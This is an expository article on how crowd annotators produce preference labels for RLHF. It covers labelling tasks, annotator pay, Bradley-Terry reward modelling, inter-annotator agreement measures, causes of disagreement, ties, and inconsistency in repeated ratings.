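# How crowd annotators actually produce preference labels: the empirical evidence

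## The labelling job and four ways to read a label

A preference label records which of two or more answers from a language model to the same prompt a person judged to be better. Companies that build chatbots collect many such labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. RLHF matters most where answers can't be checked automatically. A program can test whether code runs, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that no such test exists for the pace or plot of a story.

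Annotators are the people who give the labels, whether they are paid crowd workers, trained contractors or volunteer users. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers have worked much more on what happens to labels after they are collected than on whether the labels record preferences. An annotator who clicks on the left-hand answer may be stating that she thinks it is better, but she may also be trying to teach the model something, to move the result towards what she wants, or just to get to the next item.

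### What the annotator does

HelpSteer3-Preference is an open dataset of about 40,000 items from the chip maker NVIDIA, and its guidelines describe the labelling job at its most demanding. The annotator reads a conversation between a user and a chatbot, typically a few turns long, and then two candidate answers to the last message, each about 1,700 characters long and from a different model. She first checks a list of reasons to skip the item, such as a request for medical advice or a real person's private data. If none applies, she rates each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and explains the helpfulness rating in two to ten sentences. She then chooses one of six preference options, ranging from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or a seventh option if neither answer is valid, and gives a reason in one or two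 sentences. She may use a search engine to check facts, but not a language model.

Annotators cannot mark a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the predecessor dataset, that they forced a choice to stop annotators defaulting to a neutral answer and to make them look harder at small differences. An annotator with no preference therefore still produces a label. Under NVIDIA's later guidelines, that annotator should lean slightly towards the shorter answer, so some recorded preferences for brevity come from following this rule.

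Other tasks require much less work. In *PADMÉ* (2026), annotators compare two conversations on a single named criterion. They press an arrow key to pick a side, a number to rate their confidence, and then Enter. Background documents stay closed unless the annotator opens them, and the instructions read, "You do not need any of it for most pairs." In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators choose between two research reports and explain their choice in one to three sentences, which the researchers use for auditing but not for training.

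Instructions also differ in what annotators must judge. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) asked its annotators to decide by their own judgement and "your own preference", so its labels express personal taste. NVIDIA's annotators apply a ranking of criteria, with overall helpfulness at the top and language complexity at the bottom, which makes their labels closer to judgements under a set of rules. Ghafouri and colleagues note that even the word "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so all three can answer sincerely and still disagree.

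*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a task in which the annotator writes the prompts herself. She sends the chatbot a message, sees two replies, and uses a row of buttons to record which is "more helpful and honest" and how strongly she prefers it. She then carries on the conversation from there. In a second version, she tries to provoke bad behaviour and picks the more harmful reply, so her choice marks the worse reply instead of the better one.

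Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, label answers without an employer or pay. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and presses one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its public log for April 2023 to August 2024 contains 1.8 million votes.

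### Who the annotators are

More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions labelled HelpSteer3-Preference, through the contractors Scale AI and Translated. Over half of the annotators for the general items were in the United States. The programming items required annotators with software engineering experience, about a third of whom were in India and Egypt. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes better-paid annotators as a mix of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job in the evenings and recent holders of advanced degrees.

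Annotators are paid by the task or by the hour, and the method affects how much they produce. Bai and colleagues drew about half of their regular annotators from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and half from the freelance site Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers produced 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week, because they opted into more work and their pay rewarded quicker conversations.

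*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. The median respondent earned 15 dollars an hour, and two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, mostly without pay. Of those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. These figures are at best a rough guide to preference labelling, because the survey covers many kinds of data work, including rating search results, and the organisations that ran it campaign for such workers.

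Employers also choose which annotators to keep. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers screened candidates partly on how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Bai and colleagues selected people by how well they wrote, without filtering for agreement. This difference matters when comparing agreement rates, because OpenAI's screening produces some of the agreement by selection.

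### From labels to a reward model

Developers usually clean the labels before training. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people judged most items on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). NVIDIA's researchers kept the three labels that lay closest together and averaged them. They dropped items whose closest three labels were still too far apart, such as an item labelled −3, −1, 2 and 3, where those three span four points. They then dropped items whose average rounded to zero, such as one labelled −1, −1 and 1. The first rule removed a tenth of the items and the second removed 22% of the rest. Developers often discard strength ratings too. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison at the weakest strength and treated the rest as equally strong.

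What remains is a list of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Most developers turn this list into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison and which also serves for ranking sports teams. Give answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB. Then

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

How often people choose A depends only on the gap between the two scores. They choose it half the time when the scores are equal, 73% of the time when A scores 1 point higher, and 88% when it scores 2 points higher. The reward model is a language model with an extra layer that gives each answer a single score. Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels probable, so annotators don't have to supply scores. The penalty for each label is −log P(chosen answer), which is about 0.13 if the model scored the chosen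 answer 2 points higher than the other and about 2.1 if the model scored that answer 2 points lower.

The formula can describe crowds well. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on helpfulness labels and tested it on comparisons it had not seen. The share of cases in which annotators chose the higher-scoring answer followed the curve closely. The fit was slightly worse when harmfulness labels were included.

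As a description of a person, the formula amounts to a stable quality score for each answer plus random error. That error could come from differences between annotators or from inconsistency within a single annotator. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula from one set of assumptions. Every answer has a definite value, and each annotator adds a private bias to each of the two values and picks the larger total. The difference between the two biases varies across annotators according to the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. Under these assumptions, all the randomness comes from which annotator gets the item, and the same person would give the same label every time. The paper adds that one can also derive the formula with the randomness in the comparison itself.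 In that case, a single annotator who saw one pair ten times might pick the better answer seven times and the worse one three times. A dataset in which nobody sees the same pair twice cannot show which account is right.

Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that developers who collect one label per pair also assume that a different annotator, wording or context would have led to the same underlying scores.

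The assumption that each option has a single score is known to fail in some cases. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different attribute decides each comparison, and no set of single scores fits such a circle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this among the violations of the model, along with differences in what annotators like, which pairwise labels alone cannot disentangle. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the assumption on the Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. The larger version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the smaller in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their records against other models implied 60.3%. These data concern whole chatbots, each with one score across all prompts, and the researchers present it only as a hypothesis that reward models have the same flaw.

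One advantage of comparisons is that they seem to stay stable when absolute verdicts drift. Chen and colleagues tracked Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. This stability is in the crowd's votes as a whole, and individual voters could still have been inconsistent.

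### Reporting, teaching, steering and noise

An annotator is reporting when they choose the label for the answer they judge better. The label is still a report if that judgement is hasty or wrong. Bradley-Terry scores make most sense when labels are read this way.

An annotator who is teaching chooses a label for what the AI will learn from it, even if they would have chosen differently with no AI learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019) formalize this distinction in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, using people who demonstrate a task to a robot. If walking on the grass is allowed but the robot doesn't know that, a "literal" human takes any short route, over grass or pavement, while a "pedagogic" human always crosses the grass to show the robot that it may. Similarly, an annotator who is teaching might enjoy the answer with jokes but pick the plain one, so that the chatbot doesn't learn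 to joke.

Some instructions encourage annotators to use their labels to teach the model. Bai and colleagues warned annotators to be "very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false", and asked them to use the weak middle buttons for two equally poor answers to avoid teaching bad behaviour. An annotator who follows such advice may be reporting which answer is better and teaching the model with the same click. The two readings imply different labels only when the better answer is not the one that would teach the model the better lesson.

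Milli and Dragan also proved that a learner who takes people literally when they are teaching does at least as well as one who assumes people are teaching when they are being literal. This gives developers some reason to treat labels as reports when in doubt. But the proof requires that the human and the machine share a payoff, which is not true under the next reading.

An annotator who steers gives a label they do not believe, to move the outcome towards their own interest. For example, an employee of an AI company steers if they recognise their company's chatbot by its style on Chatbot Arena and vote for it although the other answer is better. A teacher also considers more than the answers on the screen, but wants the AI to turn out well by the task's standard.

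Noise is variation that depends on nothing stable in the answers or the annotator, such as a misclick or a random choice between two answers she did not read. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models noise by adding a number to the formula for the annotator's commitment, which scales the effect of the score gap. The formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model when this number is 1, and the labels are random when it is 0.

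This list deliberately omits systematic bias, a consistent pull towards some feature that the label is not meant to measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the standard case, an annotator who rewards confidence in a wrong answer. Her label is a sincere report of a mistaken judgement, because she believes the confident answer is better. She is not teaching, since she doesn't want the AI to bluff, and she is not steering, since she has no interest to serve. Her labels are not noise either, because they consistently depend on the answer's tone.

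The difference matters in practice because more labels average out noise but not bias. Suppose B deserves a score half a point above A, but A's confident tone is worth a full point to the typical annotator. Annotators will then choose A about 62% of the time. Training the reward model on ten times as many labels will only make it more likely to score A above B.

Bias can also come from a lack of effort. An annotator who satisfices gives an answer good enough to finish the task without looking for the best one. This produces noise if she clicks at random and bias if she always picks the answer on the right. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of the items and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether stronger models' answers had appeared second more often or whether annotators favoured the answer they had read last.

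Each reading implies something different about what happens when a researcher changes the conditions.

| Reading | The same item comes round again | People learn that an AI is training on their labels | People gain a stake in the result | An answer's surface changes and its content stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Same label, except on near-ties | No change | No change | No change, or a consistent shift if the surface biases the judgement |
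| Teaching | Same label while the lesson stays the same | Shift towards what the AI ought to learn | No change, unless the stake alters the lesson | Shift only where style is part of the lesson |
| Steering | Same label while the interest stays the same | Shift if training gives the label power over something they want | Shift towards their own interest | No change, unless the style betrays which model wrote the answer |
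| Noise | A match no more often than chance | No change | No change | No consistent shift |

Repeating an item only separates noise from consistent labelling. An annotator who consistently tries to teach or steer passes a repeat test as easily as one who reports honestly. So does one who always clicks on the right, unless the researcher swaps the two answers. Surface changes like this expose bias. To tell reporting from teaching or steering, researchers have to change what annotators believe about how their labels will be used, or what they stand to gain. The checks that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for preference data (repeated items, reworded items, shuffled order, comparison across annotators) include neither change. They are concerned with non-attitudes, which are answers from people who hold no opinion, and constructed preferences, which people form while answering.

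The table's categories are neater than annotators' actual behaviour. The same person can report on some items and guess on others. Telling annotators that an AI is learning might also just make them more careful, which would reduce noise without any teaching. The sign of teaching is a shift in a particular direction, towards labels that the same people would not give if nothing were learning.

### Measuring agreement

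The most common evidence about labels is inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same label to the same item. The simplest measure is a percentage. If two annotators label 100 pairs and choose the same answer on 63, their agreement is 63%. Bai and colleagues also found an average agreement of 63% between their own researchers and their crowd workers.

With two options, though, a pair of people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement to expect by chance, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance. If each annotator picks the left answer half the time, both pick left by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both pick right in another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50 and

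kappa = (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance depends on how often each annotator picks each side. If both annotators had picked the left answer 70% of the time, chance alone would produce 58% agreement, and the same 63 matches would give a kappa of only 0.12. On scales with several steps, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. With the quadratic weights that NVIDIA uses, a disagreement between −3 and +3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and +1.

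Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, even when some of them skip items, so it suits crowd work, where hundreds of people each label a different handful. In the example, observed disagreement is 0.37 and chance disagreement is a little over 0.50, so alpha is also 0.26.

All of these figures depend on which labels are included. The weighted kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.489 on the raw labels and 0.878 after the researchers removed outlying labels and undecided items. Two annotators can also agree and still be wrong, for example when the same confident tone misleads them both.

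A low kappa is just as ambiguous. The two annotators in the example might see a clear winner in 26 of the 100 pairs and choose at random on the other 74, which gives 26 + 37 = 63 matches. Or they might both have stable preferences but want different things from a chatbot in 37 of the pairs. Kappa is 0.26 either way. If they labelled the same pairs again, each annotator would match her own earlier labels on about 63 pairs in the first case and on all 100 in the second.

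## How often annotators agree with one another

### The first published rates

In the spring of 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and reported early rates of agreement on chatbot answers. The contractors who labelled its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, which OpenAI had not screened and whose labels it did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. If annotators pick each side equally often, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. Screening probably explains little of the agreement, since the unscreened group agreed at least as often.

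The contractors did share some standard. OpenAI's researchers split them into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four of the groups and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of people in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of people in the fifth group. They could not have predicted the fifth group's choices that well if the labels had been mostly guesses.

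Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported 63% agreement, which they called "poor" compared with OpenAI's. They measured this on about 320 comparisons and suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. OpenAI measured agreement among labellers who worked from the same detailed instructions, while Anthropic measured agreement between its own researchers and crowd workers, whom it had largely left to define helpfulness for themselves. Near-ties can't fully explain Anthropic's low rate, because it had already excluded the weakest preferences.

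Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, although it was trained to predict the workers' choices. One would expect this if each worker's choices combine a shared standard with individual variation, because training on many people's labels averages out the variation. The result doesn't show whether the variation comes from personal taste or carelessness.

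### Agreement after filtering

Reported agreement is much higher in later datasets, partly because their makers discard labels. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness in NVIDIA's initial ratings of single answers. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest ratings for each answer, and removed the work of people who often disagreed with others. It reached 0.791 after they dropped items on which ratings still differed by more than two points. By then, they and their contractor had excluded about half of all annotations.

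Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which they attribute to strict recruitment and to removing weak annotators, outlying labels and disputed items. Like the 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, this figure covers only the labels kept after filtering. The researchers dropped disputed items because the task may have been too subjective or because annotators may have missed something important. Only the second reason implies an error, since careful people can disagree on a subjective task.

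### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied individual labels from two datasets, including labels that NVIDIA had filtered out. The first, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. Its 189 annotators, recruited through the website Prolific, chose the better answer or a tie and marked each preference as slight or significant. The second, HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs, each annotated by three to five people from a pool of roughly 1,000. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 rather than comparing answers directly, so Zhang and colleagues treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

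The weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues classed a pair as "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every annotator had recorded a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Annotators had significant preferences for opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

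The share of pairs on which annotators disagree depends on how many people judge each pair. Suppose there are no ties and each annotator independently departs from a common verdict 12% of the time. Two annotators will then split on 21% of pairs, three on 32% and four on 40%. A dataset with more annotators per pair will therefore show more disagreement even if its annotators are no less reliable.

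The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. The table gives the share of diverging pairs with each cause. The shares add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": a description of such a server, or an imitation of its command prompt |
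| Length | 38% | 44% | Whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift: 356 words or 53 |
| Format | 20% | 32% | The difference between two regional hot pots: a numbered list or text under headings |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky": two different pastiches |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Schrödinger's cat: an explanation that brings in the Copenhagen interpretation, or a plainer one |
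| Safety | 16% | 0% | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically: a statement that there are none, or a list |
| Limits of ability | 4% | 4% | A sum in garbled spelling: a statement that no one can evaluate it, or an attempt |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | A video game about overthrowing the US government: a refusal, or ideas for the game |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged: a general remark about privilege, or a correction |
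| Errors | 14% | 24% | A question in number theory: one answer wrongly offers a method for finding primes |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but the causes also depend on the prompts. Disagreements over two kinds of refusal made up a fifth of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot.

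These shares are rough because the samples are small and the three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, counting a match only when two researchers listed exactly the same causes. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

### The item, the annotator or the question

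*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces it to three sources: the data, the task and the annotators. The three are hard to separate in an ordinary dataset. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate them by collecting several sets of labels for the same items.

In one study, 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset in two formats. In the rating format, a student saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 5. In the comparison format, the student saw both answers, chose one or neither, and said whether the chosen answer was a little better or much better. The same two students judged each pair in both formats, at different times and with the items in a new order. The researchers asked about the "quality" of answers and deliberately left the term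 undefined.

Agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. This is evidence against the common argument for collecting comparisons because people make them more reliably than ratings.

However, the students mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when the two students' scores were at least three points apart. About 10% of items were ambiguous as ratings and 13% as comparisons. The overlap between these sets was 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no shared items) to 1 (identical sets). Two unrelated sets of this size would overlap by about 0.11, so some items are hard to judge in either format.

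Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item, but their results could also reflect inconsistency in each student's own judgments. A student's verdicts from ratings and comparisons matched 60% of the time, while two students working in the same format matched 54% of the time on ratings and 59% on comparisons. The gap is wider after correction for chance, with a kappa of 0.50 for one student across formats and about 0.4 for two students in the same format. But no student judged the same pair twice in the same format, so a student's verdict may have changed because of the format, or she may have answered differently that day in any format. If many disagreements are chance slips, they will also fall on different items each time.

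*Safe RLHF* (2023) offers clearer evidence that agreement depends on what annotators are asked. Crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. When asked for a single preference, annotators have to decide how much safety to give up for a more useful answer, and they may decide differently even if they see the same strengths and weaknesses. With separate questions, the developer makes that decision later.

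### Ties

When annotators can declare a tie, two of them can disagree by choosing opposite winners, or by one choosing a winner while the other sees no difference. A single agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared two groups of annotators on 209 pairs of answers from the Chinese model Baichuan2-13B. One group was made up of highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of special training, and the other was hired from the general public. Each group judged whether the first answer was better, the same or worse. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the rest, about a quarter, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

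Counting only verdicts that name a winner, the researchers report that the two groups agreed on 77% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 6.5%. On the other 16.5%, only one group must have named a winner. So when both groups named a winner, they chose the same answer about 92% of the time.

Forcing annotators to pick a winner would have made the groups appear to disagree much more. If each "same" verdict had been replaced by a random choice, the groups would have picked opposite winners on about a quarter of the pairs. A developer who saw only those labels might conclude that training annotators changes what they prefer, even though most of the opposite choices would have come from pairs that at least one group thought equal. The comparison is small and uses one company's internal prompts, but any dataset without a tie option, including NVIDIA's, can turn ties into apparent disagreements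 in the same way.

The same effect appears among Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who gave the same verdict 59% of the time in the comparison format. Agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice.

How researchers handle ties can also change how much two groups of annotators appear to disagree. Two ordinary crowd workers and two experts, whom the dataset's makers had screened, judged each pair in MultiPref. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so Jha needed a rule for turning a split within a group into one verdict before comparing experts with crowd workers. The groups chose opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs when a split counted as a tie, and on 29.8% when the rule favoured the first answer. Jha's main analysis avoids such rules by keeping only the 2,885 pairs on which neither group split. The groups chose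 opposite winners on 9.2% of these.

### Does low agreement mean noise?

Zhang and colleagues reject the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats disagreement as random error. They find that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, and conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

The taxonomy alone can't establish this. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the annotators, and they classified only pairs where annotators disagreed. In one pair, an answer about necklaces is nearly seven times as long as the other. The annotators may have disagreed about length, but two people who didn't care about length and chose at random could have produced the same labels. If pairs with full agreement differ in length just as often, length explains little of the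 disagreement.

The strength of annotators' preferences suggests that near-ties don't explain all of their disagreement. MultiPref's annotators could choose a tie or a slight preference when they couldn't separate two answers, yet in 11% of the pairs they recorded significant preferences in opposite directions. Honest guessing between near-equal answers would rarely produce this, though careless clicking could. Jha found that expert and crowd verdicts differed on 48% of the pairs from closely matched models and on 51% of the pairs from the models furthest apart in quality. If near-ties explained the disagreement, it should have fallen as the gap between models grew. This is weaker evidence, because a model that is better on average can still give a similar or worse answer to a particular prompt.

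A more direct test of whether disagreement is noise is whether stable characteristics of the annotators predict it, since they could not predict noise. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental health safety testing, notes that demographic factors predicted substantial disagreement in DICES, a dataset of safety judgements. It attributes the disagreement among its own expert raters to the frameworks and norms they apply rather than to their demographics.

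*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows that a low agreement figure can reveal little about individual annotators. Seven English and psychology students, selected from 70 applicants and trained for the task, read 60 pairs of short stories and chose the better story in each pair, with no ties allowed. One story in each pair came from a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, and the other came from a model without such training. The students' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.070, close to what random choices would produce.

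At least one of the seven students was not choosing at random. A student who guessed on all 60 pairs would have about a 95% chance of picking the reasoning model's story between 37% and 63% of the time. One student picked it 80% of the time, and a habit of clicking on one side can't explain this because the researchers had shuffled the order of the stories. Another picked it 36.7% of the time, just outside the range. The researchers also checked completion times and how much the results depended on any one person, and concluded that the students weighed the qualities of a story differently. Some of the other students may still have guessed on many pairs.

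The researchers suggest that recent models' stories differ so little in quality that readers' tastes dominate the ratings. Earlier work used the same scale on stories that differed more in quality and found moderately reliable average ratings. Agreement can therefore fall as models improve, even if annotators work just as carefully.

Random variation is just as easy to mistake for a difference in taste. Cases where both experts choose one answer and both crowd workers choose the other don't, on their own, show that the two groups want different things. Suppose that all four people share one standard, that there are no ties, and that each person independently departs from the standard 18% of the time. Among the pairs on which each group is unanimous, the groups will still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time, which is close to Jha's 9.2%.

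### High agreement and shared bias

High agreement doesn't prove good judgement either. The story researchers also built an automatic judge from language models, in five configurations, and tuned it to match human ratings from the earlier work. It rated the reasoning model's story higher in 98.3% of the pairs, while the students gave that model 55.2% of their votes. The judge's preference was consistent across all five configurations and was partly related to sentence length. Anyone who looked only at agreement would have trusted the configurations more than the students.

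Dsouza and Kovatchev found something similar when they derived labels from language models by checking which answer each model assigned the higher probability. Most pairs of models they compared agreed with a kappa above 0.8, twice the students' figure, but the models agreed only moderately with the students. Annotators who hand their work to the same chatbot could raise agreement in the same way.

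Annotators can agree because they share a bias. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowd workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Two workers who both reward a link without opening it will agree, and a third who checks it will look unreliable. A filter that keeps the three closest labels may then remove the only correct one.

Agreement also doesn't show whether annotators are reporting their judgements, trying to teach the model or trying to steer it. People who want to teach the same lesson or who share an interest will agree as readily as people who share a judgement. Agreement between people doesn't measure inconsistency within one annotator's answers either. Ghafouri and colleagues rely partly on that inconsistency when they argue that much current practice models noise as signal.

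## Whether annotators give the same answer twice

Repeated judgements would help distinguish unstable preferences from differences between people, but in most preference datasets the same person rarely judges the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing more than once, more or less by accident.

### Answers without opinions

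Their expectations come from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The survey methodologist Jon Krosnick later suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey offers "I don't know" as an option, the distribution of answers changes a great deal. An annotator who has to pick one of two chatbot answers, with no option for a tie, is in much the same position as Converse's respondents.

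The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem, which he called constructed preference. People often form a preference while they are answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, and a different question brings different ones to mind. In gambling experiments, people chose one of two bets but valued the other more highly when asked to put a number on each. People also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

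A constructed preference still carries some information. If an annotator would choose answer A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that she has a weak preference for A and that a developer can reasonably train on it. The Bradley-Terry formula would represent this preference as a small gap between two scores. A non-attitude carries no information, because the annotator has no underlying preference for her choices to reflect. If her choice depends on the wording of a question or the order of the answers, the reward model may learn to respond to wording or order.

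In principle, repeating an item exactly should reveal non-attitudes, and rewording it should reveal constructed preferences. The researchers admit that the two overlap. Choosing between two concrete texts is often easier than taking a position on a policy, so they don't claim that every label resembles an answer to Converse's questions.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and most of them then talked to chatbots about topics they chose. After the opening message, a participant saw answers from up to four models and rated each by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The site recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, and in every later turn the participant rated two answers from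 that model.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find 683 pairs of nearly identical items, each pair rated by the same participant. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences in both of their datasets. Of the 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine for the typical annotator. The median is surprisingly far above the pooled rate, most likely because the two figures were calculated from different sets of pairs. An appendix lists 43,933 pairs with similar prompts, and in 54.9% of these the scores were at least 15 points apart. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 pairs of answers that participants rated against each other in opening turns,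 so most of the 43,933 are probably different models' answers to the same question. A participant who gives one of these answers 80 and another 40 is expressing a preference rather than being inconsistent.

The average gap, reported as 23.7 points for PRISM, supports the same conclusion. For the 683 pairs to average that much, the 136 inconsistent ones would have to differ by more than 60 points on average, even if all the others differed by 14. An average of 23.7 is unsurprising in the larger set, where more than half of the pairs differ by at least 15 points. The 56.4% is therefore poor evidence about consistency, and the 19.9% is the figure to examine.

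That figure also has problems, because nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the participant may have reacted to a real, if small, difference. The researchers narrowed the 65 to 44 in which the same model had produced both answers, and sorted these by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Classification | Cases | Basis for the classification | Example |
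|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The content gives no plausible reason for a preference | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | There are several defensible ways to judge the answer | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A score suggests that the annotator misread the answer or the task | A reply that only repeated the question: 47 and 1 |
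| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The content involves contested values and the scores are moderate | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

Non-attitudes make up 57% of this table, but the researchers only classified cases in which the scores differed. The figure therefore can't be taken as the share of non-attitudes among all labels, or even among repeated labels, and the researchers say the exercise can't give a base rate.

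The classification also depends heavily on the content. The researchers looked for non-attitudes where they could think of no reason to prefer any response, and all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified that way. Unstable preferences about these probably do a chatbot little harm. Only four of the 44 cases involved values. The paper argues that unreliable answers are common for the value judgements that matter most in alignment, but a sample with so much small talk and so few value judgements gives little support for this.

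The researchers describe the two ratings in each case as coming from different occasions, but PRISM's design makes this doubtful. In an opening turn, every answer comes from a different model, whereas in later turns the participant rates two samples from the same model side by side. Two identical answers from one model would most naturally appear together in a later turn. One of the examples is a reply to a user's thanks for some advice, and people don't often send such a message twice and get the same answer. If the identical answers were on one screen, the different scores can't show an opinion changing over time, and careless use of the sliders seems more likely. Four of the nine PRISM examples the researchers print include a score of exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle.

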